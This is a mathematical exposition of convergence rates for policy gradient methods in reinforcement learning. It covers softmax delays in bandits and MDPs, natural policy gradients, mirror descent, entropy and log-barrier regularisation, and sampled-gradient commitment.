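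The 0.1 arm causes the best arm's logit to fall further behind the 0.9 arm's. Let $x$ be the probability of the best arm and $z$ that of the 0.1 arm, both small by now. The mean reward is $0.9+0.1x-0.8z$. While the policy still sometimes picks the 0.1 arm, the mean can stay below 0.9, which gives the 0.9 arm a positive advantage of $0.8z-0.1x$. Its logit rises at almost that rate, since its probability is close to one. The best arm has an advantage of about 0.1, but its logit rises only at about $0.1x$. The best arm's logit rises faster than the 0.9 arm's only when $0.1x>0.8z-0.1x$, which means $x>4z$. Training must therefore first make the 0.1 arm more than four times rarer than the best arm, and the 0.1 arm's logit falls more slowly as the arm becomes rarer. If the middle reward were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the required ratio would be 44.5 instead of 4.

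With $c$ at about 0.0038, the $5/(c^2t)$ bound guarantees a reward within 0.05 of the best only after about 7 million steps, roughly a thousand times as many as the run takes. A low probability for the best arm does slow learning, as the bound implies, but the bound greatly overstates the slowdown here.

Starting with equal probabilities avoids the trap, but training can still be slow if there are many actions. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that, on some single-state problems, softmax training stays at least 0.9 below the optimum for a number of steps proportional to the number of actions. To see why this is plausible, suppose that one of a million actions gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and the step size is 1. While the best action's probability $p$ is small, it grows by about $p^2$ per step, so it takes about a million steps to rise from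 one in a million to 0.1. The best action's starting probability matters in the same way when engineers fine-tune a language model, but there pretraining has already set it.

### A chain of delays

In the three-armed bandit, the delay comes from one unlucky starting policy. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, showed that an MDP can create such delays by itself, even from a uniform policy, and pass them on from state to state. For every discount factor between 0.96 and 1 and every large enough number of states, they construct an MDP on which softmax training needs at least

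$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps to bring the average shortfall over all states down to 0.07. Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed positive constants, and the optimal values in the chain at the heart of the MDP are close to 1. The effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears in an exponent of an exponent, so the bound is doubly exponential in it.

The usual explanations for slow training do not apply. Each state has at most three actions, the gradients are exact, and the initial policy is uniform. Each episode's starting state is drawn uniformly from all the states, so the distribution mismatch coefficient is at most $|\mathcal S|$. The result covers every step size below $(1-\gamma)^2/5$, including all those that the two convergence theorems for MDPs allow.

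The left-right system has a mild version of the problem. Crossing from left to right has a negative advantage until the system has learned to stay on the right, so training at first makes the correct action less likely. Li and colleagues link many such states in a chain whose length is proportional to the effective horizon. In states 1 and 2, the system chooses between a reward near $+1$ and one near $-1$, and the episode effectively ends. In each later state $s$ it can do one of the following:

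- *stop*, and collect about 0.5;
- *pass*, which pays nothing now and leads to state $s-1$;
- *gamble*, which pays slightly less than stopping but has a small chance of leading to state $s-2$.

The optimal policy passes all the way down the chain and collects the reward near 1. But passing is worthwhile only once the policy has learned to choose well in the states further down. It improves slowly in states 1 and 2, because the MDP contains many copies of each and training rarely visits any one copy. Learning to choose well there takes a number of steps proportional to $|\mathcal S|/\eta$, and during those steps training makes passing less likely in state 3.

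Suppose state $s-2$ takes $t$ steps to learn. During those steps, passing has a negative advantage in state $s$. Ignoring constants, the logit of passing in state $s$ falls to about $-\tfrac12\log t$ and its probability to about $1/t$. This alone would make the delay in state $s$ roughly proportional to $t$, because the number of steps an action needs to recover is inversely proportional to its probability.

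The option to gamble makes recovery take longer. State $s-2$ becomes valuable before state $s-1$ does, so gambling overtakes stopping before passing becomes worthwhile. The logit for stopping then falls to nearly the same level as the logit for passing. The three logits always sum to zero, because they start at zero and their derivatives sum to zero. Two of them are near $-\tfrac12\log t$, so the logit for gambling must be near $\log t$. The probability of passing is then about $t^{-1/2}/t=t^{-3/2}$, and recovery takes about $t^{3/2}$ steps.

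Moving two states along the chain therefore raises the learning time to the power of 1.5. If state 1 needs 1,000 steps, this rule gives about 32,000 for state 3, 5.6 million for state 5, 13 billion for state 7 and more than $10^{15}$ for state 9.

The chain contains only a tiny fraction of the MDP's states, so slow learning there would hardly affect the average over all states. Li and colleagues therefore add states that feed into the chain, each with a tempting way to end the episode early. These added states make up more than a third of all states, and over 90% of them stay at least 0.22 below their optimal value until the policy has learned how to act in the chain. This produces the average shortfall of 0.07.

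The $1/t$ theorem still applies to this MDP, but $c$ is so small that the guarantee is useless. No bound polynomial in the number of states and the effective horizon can cover softmax training on every MDP. We can't infer from this how often ordinary problems behave the same way, since the construction uses carefully tuned rewards and the number of states must be at least a constant times $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$. Even at the lowest discount factor the theorem allows, $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$ is above 200 million.

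### Getting out of the corner faster

Researchers describe an almost deterministic policy as being near a corner, because the possible action probabilities form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, with one deterministic policy at each corner. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, proved that sensitivity to the starting parameters is unavoidable when gradient ascent maximises an expectation under softmax. They proposed replacing softmax with the escort transform,

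$$\pi(a)=\frac{|\theta_a|^p}{\sum_{a'}|\theta_{a'}|^p},\qquad p\ge1.$$

Differentiating the transform gives a factor of $\pi(a)^{1-1/p}$ in place of softmax's $\pi(a)$. With $p=2$, the derivative for an action with a probability of one in a million is multiplied by a thousandth instead of a millionth. According to *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021), the transform guarantees fast escape from near-deterministic policies, but it behaves more like softmax as $p$ grows.

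Older remedies for slow convergence include natural policy gradients and entropy bonuses. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, keep softmax but multiply each action's contribution to the gradient by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on the action's "delight", which is its advantage times its surprisal, $-\log\pi(a)$. Rare actions get a weight near 1 if they turn out well and near 0 if they turn out badly. A temperature setting controls how sharp this distinction is. At zero temperature, the update keeps only the contributions of actions with positive advantage.

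With the same three arms at probabilities 0.01, 0.97 and 0.02, the policy is stuck on the 0.9 arm. The ordinary gradient is $+0.0012$ for the best arm's logit and $+0.0146$ for the 0.9 arm's, so the best arm falls further behind. At zero temperature, the new update gives $+0.0010$ and $-0.0007$, so the best arm gains on the 0.9 arm. The difference comes from the 0.1 arm. Making a bad action less likely shifts most of its probability to whichever action is already dominant, and the new update leaves out that contribution.

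Mei and Osband prove a bound on the escape time for the zero-temperature method in the limit of infinitely small steps. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the initial probability of all arms other than the dominant arm $j$. The theorem requires $\varepsilon_0$ to be small and the best arm to have at least a $1/K$ share of it. The time until the best arm draws level with arm $j$, or the policy leaves the region where these conditions hold, is then at most

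$$\frac{4K}{\big(r(a^*)-r(j)\big)\,\varepsilon_0}\,\log\frac{\pi_0(j)}{\pi_0(a^*)}.$$

The paper describes this as logarithmic in the initial probability ratio. But the bound also contains $1/\varepsilon_0$, which is a million if the dominant arm starts at probability 0.999999. The method stops the best arm from falling further behind, but the best arm's logit still moves slowly while that arm's probability is low.

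If the best arm's probability is much smaller than the theorem requires, even the direction of the update can be wrong. With probabilities of 0.000001, 0.99 and 0.009999, the zero-temperature update still raises the 0.9 arm's logit hundreds of times as much as the best arm's. The 0.9 arm's logit still rises more if these probabilities change slightly, so the set of such policies has positive area, not measure zero as Mei and Osband describe it.

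They also prove global convergence at a $1/t$ rate for bandits and tabular MDPs, but with a different update. It adds the step size times any positive advantage to the logit, without multiplying by the action's probability. That omits the factor that makes softmax slow, so the theorems do not establish how the probability-weighted gradient behaves over a whole run.

Mei and Osband ran simulations with rewards of 1, $1-\Delta$ and 0, and a starting policy that chose the $1-\Delta$ arm about 98% of the time. As they reduced $\Delta$ from 0.5 to 0.01, the escape time grew faster than $1/\Delta$ with the ordinary gradient and roughly in proportion to $1/\Delta$ with the new method.

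Discarding bad outcomes can also do harm. Mei and Osband give an example in which one parameter sets the probability $p$ of the same action in two equally likely states. The action earns 10 in one state and loses 100 in the other, and the alternative earns nothing, so the best choice is $p=0$. The ordinary gradient reaches this optimum, but the zero-temperature method settles at $p=1/11$, with an expected loss of about 4 per episode, because it ignores most of the evidence from the state where the action loses 100.

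The method still worked in a neural network, where all the images share parameters. Mei and Osband first trained a small network to give the same wrong digit for every image of a handwritten digit, for between 1 and 10,000 steps. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to label the images correctly, with a reward of 1 for each correct label. After 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the ordinary policy gradient's error was higher the longer the earlier training had lasted, while the new method's error was about the same regardless of how long it had lasted.

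## Do natural gradients, mirror descent and entropy bonuses remove the delay?

In softmax training, each logit's derivative includes the action's own probability as a factor, which slows learning. The natural policy gradient (NPG), which Kakade introduced in 2001, cancels this factor.

### Measuring steps in action probabilities

An ordinary gradient step follows the direction that raises expected reward most for a given distance in parameter space. The same distance can mean very different changes in behaviour. Raising one logit by 1 turns an even choice between two actions into 73% against 27%, but it only takes an action from one in a million to 2.7 in a million. NPG measures distance by the change in action probabilities instead, using the Fisher information matrix

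$$F(\theta)=\mathbb E_{s\sim d,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)^\top\big].$$

For a small parameter change $\delta$, $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$ approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the states the policy visits. The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$ is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The NPG update is $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta F^\dagger\nabla V$, where $F^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $F$. $F$ has no ordinary inverse for a softmax policy, because adding the same number to every logit in a state doesn't change the policy.

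For a tabular softmax policy the matrix algebra collapses. The part of $F$ belonging to state $s$ is $d(s)\,(\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top)$, and the gradient for that state is $\frac{d(s)}{1-\gamma}(\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top)A$. Multiplying by the pseudoinverse cancels both the state's visits and the action's probability. Up to a shift that doesn't affect the policy, what remains is

$$\theta_{s,a}\leftarrow\theta_{s,a}+\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}A^\pi(s,a),\qquad \pi(a|s)\leftarrow\frac{\pi(a|s)\,\exp\!\big(\eta A^\pi(s,a)/(1-\gamma)\big)}{Z(s)},$$

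where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the multiplicative-weights update, long familiar from online learning.

In the bandit with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary gradient needed more than 7,000 steps to leave the 0.9 arm from the bad start. With NPG and the same step size of 2/5, the first update raises the best arm's logit by 0.340 and the 0.9 arm's by 0.300. This difference of 0.04 is the same at every later step, whatever the probabilities are. The two arms become equally likely after about 40 steps, and the best arm's probability passes 99% after roughly 155. After that, the shortfall shrinks by a factor of ten about every 58 steps.

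### A bound without the number of states

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, starting from equal probabilities and with exact gradients, NPG's shortfall after $T$ steps is at most

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{\eta T}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2T}.$$

With any step size of at least $(1-\gamma)^2\log|\mathcal A|$, NPG therefore comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in at most $\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon}$ steps. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states or the mismatch coefficient, and the step size has no upper limit.

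The proof again uses the performance difference lemma. Write $\pi_t$ for the policy after $t$ steps, $V_t$ for its value and $d^*$ for the optimal policy's visits. The update expresses each advantage as a log-ratio of successive policies, $A_t=\frac{1-\gamma}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}Z_t}{\pi_t}$. Substituting this into the lemma gives

$$V^*(\rho)-V_t(\rho)=\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^*}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1})+\log Z_t(s)\Big].$$

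Now add up the shortfalls over all steps. The KL terms cancel in pairs and leave at most the starting divergence, which is no more than $\log|\mathcal A|$ for a uniform policy. The $\log Z_t$ terms are never negative, and a second use of the lemma shows that a large $\log Z_t$ forces a large improvement:

$$\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^*}\log Z_t(s)\le\frac{V_{t+1}(d^*)-V_t(d^*)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Values cannot rise by more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total, so these terms add at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. The value of every state never falls, so the last policy is at least as good as the average one. Dividing by $T$ gives the bound.

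The proof of gradient domination had to switch from weighting states by the current policy's visits to weighting them by the optimal policy's, which introduced the mismatch coefficient. The strength of NPG's update at a state doesn't depend on how often the policy visits it, so this proof can use the optimal policy's weighting throughout. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states because the starting divergence is averaged over states, not summed.

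The NPG bound is far smaller than the earlier bounds. For the left-right system with halved rewards and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the number of steps that guarantees this accuracy falls from 75 billion to 2,000. In the 602-state chain where every episode starts at the wrong end, about 720,000 steps are enough to bring the shortfall below 1, even though the mismatch coefficient is infinite. On the MDPs of Li and colleagues, softmax training takes time doubly exponential in the effective horizon, while the NPG bound grows only with the square of the horizon and doesn't depend on the number of states.

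Training is still slow when two actions are nearly equal in value, though choosing the worse one then loses little reward. If the middle arm of the bandit had a reward of 0.99, the best arm would gain only 0.004 per step and take about 1,550 steps to pass 99%. Cen and Chi use a lower bound by Khodadadian and colleagues to show that no guarantee for constant-step NPG can improve on $1/T$ across all MDPs, because the gap between the best action and the next can be arbitrarily small.

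### The price is knowing every advantage

NPG requires the advantage of every action in every state, including actions the policy has never tried. In the bandit, anyone with that information could pick the best arm immediately instead of taking 155 steps. The ordinary gradient requires less information, because its entry for each action is the action's probability times its advantage, which a system can estimate by acting and recording what happens. To recover the advantage itself, the system has to divide by the probability, and an action with a probability of one in a million is sampled, on average, once per million tries.

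NPG's success on the chain depends on the assumption of exact advantages. It starts with the correct advantages in the states next to the reward, so the policy learns to move right in those states first, and the improvement then spreads back towards the start. A uniform policy has less than one chance in $10^{280}$ of reaching the reward within a few hundred steps, so a system that learned only from its own episodes would have no evidence that the reward existed. NPG removes the delay in using information about rare actions but doesn't help collect it.

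### Policy mirror descent

NPG belongs to a wider family called policy mirror descent. Lan (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the idea from a classical optimisation method of Nemirovski and Yudin. In each state, the next policy solves

$$\pi_{k+1}(\cdot|s)=\arg\max_{p}\Big\{\eta_k\sum_a p(a)\,Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)-D\big(p,\pi_k(\cdot|s)\big)\Big\}.$$

The first term favours actions with high $Q$-values, and the second penalises distance from the current policy. If $D$ is the KL divergence, the solution is the NPG update. If $D$ is half the squared Euclidean distance, the solution is to add $\eta_kQ$ to the probabilities and project the result onto the nearest valid distribution. This method, projected $Q$-ascent, is projected gradient ascent without the factor for how often the policy visits the state. It puts probability exactly 1 on the best arm after 26 steps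 on the same bandit, with the same bad start and step size.

Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, extends the NPG bound to the whole family and to any starting policy that gives every action some probability. With a constant step size, the shortfall after $k$ steps is at most

$$\frac{1}{k+1}\Big(\frac{D_0}{\eta(1-\gamma)}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big),$$

where $D_0$ is the distance from the starting policy to an optimal one, averaged over the states the optimal policy visits. For NPG and a deterministic optimal policy, $D_0$ is the average of $\log(1/\pi_0(a^*|s))$. An optimal action that starts at one in a million therefore contributes 13.8, where the delay under the ordinary gradient grows with the million itself. For the bad start of the bandit, the bound guarantees a reward within 0.05 of the best after about 250 steps. The corresponding guarantee for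 the ordinary gradient was 7 million.

Growing step sizes give linear convergence, which means that the error shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step. Xiao proves this for the simple rule $\eta_{k+1}=\eta_k/\gamma$, provided the first step is large enough. The number of steps needed is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big\|\frac{d^{\pi^*}_\rho}{\rho}\Big\|_\infty\log\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}.$$

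Dividing $\varepsilon$ by ten now adds a fixed number of steps instead of multiplying the total by ten. The formula depends on the mismatch coefficient again, but the coefficient is only 1.9 for the left-right system with evenly split starts, and the formula gives about 100 steps. By the hundredth step, the step size is nearly 38,000 times its original value, so the penalty on moving away from the current policy is almost zero. Without the penalty, the update picks the action with the highest $Q$-value in every state, which is policy iteration. Xiao therefore describes these methods as inexact versions of policy iteration.

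More careful step-size schedules remove the coefficient. *Optimal Convergence Rate for Exact Policy Mirror Descent* (2023) uses step sizes that adapt to the policy during training, and *Strongly-polynomial time and validation analysis of policy gradient methods* (2024) obtains a linear rate from every starting state by raising the step size at fixed intervals. Lan had avoided the coefficient by measuring progress from the states that an optimal policy visits in the long run.

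These rates still assume exact $Q$-values. If the estimates can be wrong by up to $\tau$, Xiao's bound for growing steps levels off at $\frac{4\tau}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ times the mismatch coefficient, or $760\,\tau$ in the left-right system. For this bound to guarantee a final shortfall below 0.1, every $Q$-value estimate would have to be accurate to within about 0.00013, on a scale from 0 to 10.

### Does the policy settle down as well?

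All of these theorems concern the value, which can converge while the policy keeps changing. If two actions are equally good, any split of probability between them is optimal, so a policy could in principle drift among the splits forever without losing reward. *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods* (Li and Wei, 2026; not the Li and Wei of the exponential-time result) proves that, for a broad class of distance functions and any constant step size, the policies converge to a single optimal policy even when many exist.

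Li and Wei's main lemma shows that the policy converges if the shortfalls at all steps have a finite sum. The $1/k$ bound doesn't guarantee this, because $1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots$ grows without limit. They therefore study the late stage of training, when the $Q$-values are accurate enough to separate optimal actions from the rest, and show that the shortfall then falls fast enough for the sum to be finite.

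Whether training reaches an optimal policy in finitely many steps depends on the distance function. With the squared Euclidean distance, it does, and the policy then stops changing, as in the 26-step run. With the KL divergence, every action keeps a positive probability, so the policy approaches its limit without reaching it. With the less common Hellinger distance, training stops after finitely many steps only if no state has a unique best action.

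The theorem establishes that a limit exists, but the limit can depend on the starting policy. Suppose two arms give a reward of 1, a third gives 0, and NPG starts with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The logits of the two good arms always rise by the same amount, so one stays six times as likely as the other, and their probabilities converge to 6/7 and 1/7. Knowing that training reaches the optimal value would therefore not be enough to predict how often the system picks each arm.

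### What TRPO and PPO keep

Engineers rarely run exact NPG. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, maximises an estimate of the one-period objective while keeping the average KL divergence from the current policy below a fixed limit. When the limit is small, the objective is nearly linear in the parameter change $\delta$ and the divergence is close to $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$. Solving this simplified problem gives a step in the NPG direction. Agarwal and colleagues note that TRPO and NPG are closely related at small step sizes, and Lan places both in the mirror-descent family.

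PPO limits each update with less computation and without the Fisher matrix. It takes several ordinary gradient steps on the same batch of sampled actions, and its objective stops improving once an action's probability has moved a set fraction, commonly 20%, in the direction that its estimated advantage favours. At the start of each batch, PPO's gradient is the ordinary policy gradient, so for a softmax policy it again contains the factor that slows learning of rare actions.

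Both algorithms try to keep each new policy close to the current one, but they don't meet most of the conditions the proofs rely on. They estimate advantages from the actions the system took, and they train neural networks, in which changing the policy in one state also changes it in others. TRPO limits only the average policy change over visited states, so a single update can greatly change behaviour in rarely visited states. The bound of $\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon}$ steps therefore doesn't apply to either algorithm as engineers use it.

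### The log barrier

Another way to avoid the delay is to keep the ordinary gradient but stop any probability from becoming too small. Agarwal and colleagues add to the value a log barrier, which is a constant $\lambda$ times the average of $\log\pi(a|s)$ over all states and actions. It tends to minus infinity as any probability approaches zero. The barrier adds $\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal S|}\big(\frac1{|\mathcal A|}-\pi(a|s)\big)$ to the derivative for each logit, so the upward push on a rare action does not shrink as the action becomes rarer.

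The barrier rules out near-stationary points at bad corners. Suppose the gradient of the combined objective has norm at most $\lambda/(2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|)$. If an action has positive advantage and is rare, the reward and the barrier both contribute positively to the gradient for its logit. Their sum can be this small only if the action's probability is at least $1/(2|\mathcal A|)$. At that probability, a large advantage would produce a larger gradient, so Agarwal and colleagues deduce that no advantage in state $s$ exceeds $2\lambda/(\mu(s)|\mathcal S|)$. The performance difference lemma then limits the shortfall to $\frac{2\lambda}{1-\gamma}$ times the mismatch coefficient.

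With $\lambda$ chosen to suit the target accuracy, the best policy met during training is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal after

$$\frac{320\,|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}\Big\|\frac{d^{\pi^*}_\rho}{\mu}\Big\|_\infty^2$$

steps. This is polynomial in every quantity, unlike any bound for plain softmax training. It is also enormous. For the left-right system it comes to well over a trillion steps, so it demonstrates that the barrier removes the exponential delay and says little about how long a real run would take.

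### The entropy bonus changes the target

Engineers more often use an entropy bonus. The entropy of a policy in a state, $-\sum_a\pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$, is largest when all actions are equally likely and zero when one action is certain. The bonus adds the discounted entropy, multiplied by a temperature $\tau$, to the value. In effect, each action earns an extra reward of $-\tau\log\pi(a|s)$, which is larger for less likely actions.

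The entropy bonus is much weaker than the barrier. Take a three-armed bandit in which one arm has a probability of one in a million, another has nearly all the rest, and both $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are 0.1. The barrier adds about 0.033 to the derivative for the rare arm's logit, while the entropy bonus adds only about 0.0000014, because the arm's probability still multiplies it. From the bad start of the usual bandit, even with a bonus of $\tau=0.1$, the 0.9 arm's logit still rises about four times as much as the best arm's on the first step. Agarwal and colleagues relied on the barrier's greater strength and left open whether the entropy bonus could achieve a polynomial rate.

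Mei and colleagues proved that ordinary softmax training with an entropy bonus converges linearly, given exact gradients and starts in every state. Without the bonus, the gradient near the optimum is at most proportional to the shortfall $\delta$, so each step removes an amount of order $\delta^2$ and the error falls like $1/t$. With the bonus, the gradient is at least proportional to $\sqrt\delta$, where $\delta$ now measures the shortfall in the regularised objective, so each step removes a fixed percentage of the shortfall. That percentage depends on the smallest probability that any action has during training, which can be tiny, so a linear rate does not guarantee a polynomial number of steps. Mei and colleagues present the bonus as an aid to optimisation more than to exploration. It favours rare actions regardless of how much the system already knows about them.

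Combining the bonus with NPG gives much better constants. Cen and Chi present a theorem in which the error shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\tau$ per step, for step sizes up to $(1-\gamma)/\tau$. This factor equals $\gamma$ at the largest permitted step size and does not depend on the number of states or the mismatch coefficient. In the bandit with $\tau=0.1$ and a step size of 2/5, the best arm overtakes the 0.9 arm after 24 steps, compared with 40 for NPG without the bonus.

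But it then stops well short of 99%. The linear rates describe convergence to the policy that maximises reward plus entropy. In a bandit, this policy gives each arm a probability proportional to $\exp(r(a)/\tau)$. At a temperature of 0.1, the three arms get

$$73.1\%,\qquad 26.9\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.01\%,$$

and further training does not change this. The mean reward is 0.973, only 0.027 below the best possible. Cen and Chi give a general limit of $\frac{\tau\log|\mathcal A|}{1-\gamma}$ on the loss, which is 0.11 here. A system trained this way would be nearly optimal by reward and still take the second-best action more than a quarter of the time. Anyone predicting its behaviour from the reward alone would expect the best arm every time.

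An entropy bonus is equivalent to penalising the KL divergence from the uniform policy. This causes bias because the uniform policy stays fixed, so the penalty keeps pulling the trained policy back towards it. Mirror descent can also use a KL penalty, but it avoids this bias by penalising divergence from the current policy, which changes during training. Fine-tuning of language models often uses a fixed reference too, namely the model before reinforcement learning. Resetting that reference occasionally brings the method closer to mirror descent.

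### Getting rid of the bias

Lowering the temperature moves the target towards the true optimum. In the bandit, a temperature of about 0.022 would give the best arm a probability of 99%. But the guarantees for the ordinary gradient with an entropy bonus weaken rapidly as the temperature falls, so Mei and colleagues considered changing the temperature during training.

Mei and colleagues' two-stage method trains with the bonus until the best arm is the most likely one, then switches the bonus off. The regularised optimum always gives better arms higher probabilities, so the second stage starts with the best arm at a probability of at least $1/K$ and avoids the bad corners. If the second stage of the usual bandit starts with the best arm at 73.1%, the bound on the shortfall after $t$ further steps is about $9.4/t$, compared with about $350{,}000/t$ from the bad start. The first stage can be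 long, because the bound on its length grows like $e^{1/\tau}$, which is about 22,000 at a temperature of 0.1 and exceeds $10^{43}$ at 0.01. The bound also depends on the gap between the two best rewards, which the engineer does not know. Mei and colleagues suggest switching when the policy has almost stopped changing.

The other option is to lower the temperature gradually, in proportion to $1/\log t$. The linear rate relied on every action keeping some minimum probability, but the probabilities of suboptimal actions must go to zero as the policy approaches the true optimum. For bandits, Mei and colleagues proved only a partial bound that depends on how quickly the smallest probability goes to zero. They conjectured that the method can converge faster than the $1/t$ rate of plain softmax training, and their simulation results were consistent with this.

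Gradual schedules have firmer support within mirror descent. Lan proved that it converges linearly to the true optimum when the regularisation shrinks as the step size grows. Li and Wei describe a later variant, homotopic policy mirror descent, which also converges linearly and reaches the optimal policy with the most entropy in the limit. If two arms tie for best, it converges to choosing each half the time, whatever its starting probabilities.

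## Do the guarantees survive when the gradient is estimated from samples?

An exact gradient uses every action's reward at every step, but a learner that samples its actions sees only the rewards of the actions it takes. It can become almost certain to choose a poor action before it has tried the best one, and then it stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake. NPG is more prone to this than plain softmax training, even though it is much faster with exact gradients.

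### How a learner can commit too early

Suppose a learner chooses between two arms that always give rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, starting with probability $1/2$ on each. NPG needs an estimate of both rewards, but the learner sees only the drawn arm's reward each round. The usual estimate is $R/\pi(a)$ for the drawn arm, its reward divided by its probability, and zero for the other arm. This is correct on average because an arm with probability 0.1 is drawn in a tenth of the rounds, and its reward is multiplied by ten when it is drawn. Sampled NPG then raises the drawn arm's logit by $\eta R/\pi(a)$ and leaves the other logit unchanged.

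Suppose the first $n$ draws are all of the 0.9 arm. Each draw raises that arm's logit by at least $0.9\,\eta$, so the better arm's probability $q_n$ is at most $e^{-0.9\eta n}$. The probability that the learner never draws the better arm is the product of $(1-q_n)$ over all $n$, which is positive because the $q_n$ shrink at least geometrically and so have a finite sum. With a step size of $2/5$, the product is about 0.155, so in more than 15% of runs the learner only ever draws the 0.9 arm. Other runs get stuck on the 0.9 arm after trying both.

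When arm $a$ is drawn and gives reward $R$, sampled softmax policy gradient raises its logit by $\eta(1-\pi(a))R$ and lowers the logit of every other arm $b$ by $\eta\,\pi(b)R$. With two arms, each draw of the worse arm, whose reward is 0.9, widens the gap between the logits by $1.8\,\eta\,q$, where $q$ is the better arm's probability. The updates shrink as $q$ does, so $q$ falls only to about $1/(1.8\,\eta\,n)$ after $n$ consecutive draws of that arm. Because the sum of $1/n$ is infinite, the learner eventually draws the better arm with probability one.

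| Draws of the 0.9 arm in a row | Better arm's probability under sampled NPG | Better arm's probability under sampled softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2% | 13% |
| 100 | about $10^{-16}$ | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | below $10^{-156}$ | 0.14% |

Under softmax, the chance of a thousand such draws in a row is less than one in 10,000. Sampled training is slow to enter a bad corner because of the same factor that made exact-gradient training slow to leave one.

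*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021), by Mei, Dai and colleagues, turns this calculation into a general test. An algorithm's committal rate on an arm $a$ is the largest exponent $\alpha$ for which the total probability of the other arms would shrink at least as fast as $1/t^\alpha$ if the sampler returned $a$ every time. To reach the best arm with probability one, an algorithm must have a committal rate of at most 1 on every suboptimal arm, because the sum of $1/t^\alpha$ is finite for any larger $\alpha$. Softmax policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1, while sampled NPG has an infinite rate. A low rate is not sufficient, since an algorithm that never updates has a rate of zero and learns nothing.

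### What a baseline changes

The argument relied on positive rewards. Subtracting 0.95 from both rewards would make them 0.05 and $-0.05$. This would make no difference with exact gradients, because the advantages would stay the same, but with sampled NPG each draw of the worse arm would lower its logit instead of raising it.

The best constant to subtract isn't known in advance, but the policy's current mean reward is a natural choice. When the better arm has probability $q$, that mean is $0.9+0.1q$. A draw of the 0.9 arm then counts as $-0.1q$ and a draw of the better arm as $0.1(1-q)$, so in this noiseless example every update makes the better arm more likely. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, report that this baseline restores NPG's guarantee of reaching the best arm. The proof they cite uses step sizes that shrink like $1/t$ and takes the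 true mean reward as the baseline. A real learner would have to estimate that mean, and they call such a baseline unrealistic.

In this example the baseline helps by changing the direction of the common updates. Lower variance in the gradient estimate, the usual textbook reason for using a baseline, can't be the whole explanation. With the mean-reward baseline, a draw of the better arm still contributes about $0.1/q$ to the estimate and happens with probability $q$, so the variance is about $0.01/q$, which grows without limit as $q$ shrinks. Chung and colleagues, who studied baselines mainly in bandits with two or three arms, had already pointed out that a method can converge while its variance explodes.

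Softmax policy gradient does not need a baseline to converge, though a baseline can allow larger steps by narrowing the range of the rewards. But when Mei and colleagues ran softmax training on ten arms with noisy rewards, starting the best arm at a probability of 2% or 3%, using the average past reward as the baseline made learning slower than using no baseline. The learner mostly drew one suboptimal arm at first, so the baseline settled near that arm's reward, and the rare draws of the best arm then raised its logit only slightly.

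### Convergence with a constant step size

Classical theory requires step sizes that shrink over time. The true gradient vanishes near a corner, so if the noise stayed the same size, it would eventually outweigh any progress. Mei and colleagues showed that the noise in softmax training also shrinks. When one arm has probability $1-\epsilon$, almost every draw changes the logits by order $\epsilon$, and larger changes happen only with probability $\epsilon$. The average squared update is therefore at most proportional to $\epsilon$. The curvature of the expected reward also shrinks near the corner, so the harm from noise and the progress from the gradient are both of order $\epsilon^2$, and progress exceeds harm if the constant step size is small enough.

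Their theorem assumes $K$ arms with rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, no two arms with the same mean, and a step size of

$$\eta=\frac{\Delta^2}{40\,K^{3/2}R_{\max}^3},$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference between any two means. The best arm's probability then tends to one almost surely, meaning with probability one. They also give a bound of $C/t$ on the expected shortfall. As with exact gradients, $C$ depends on the lowest probability that the best arm has during training. In a worst-case example, the learner makes almost no progress for a number of steps inversely proportional to the best arm's starting probability.

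*Small steps no more* (2024) removes the restriction on the step size. Still assuming bounded rewards and no ties, it proves that softmax policy gradient converges to the best arm almost surely with any constant step size, even 1,000.

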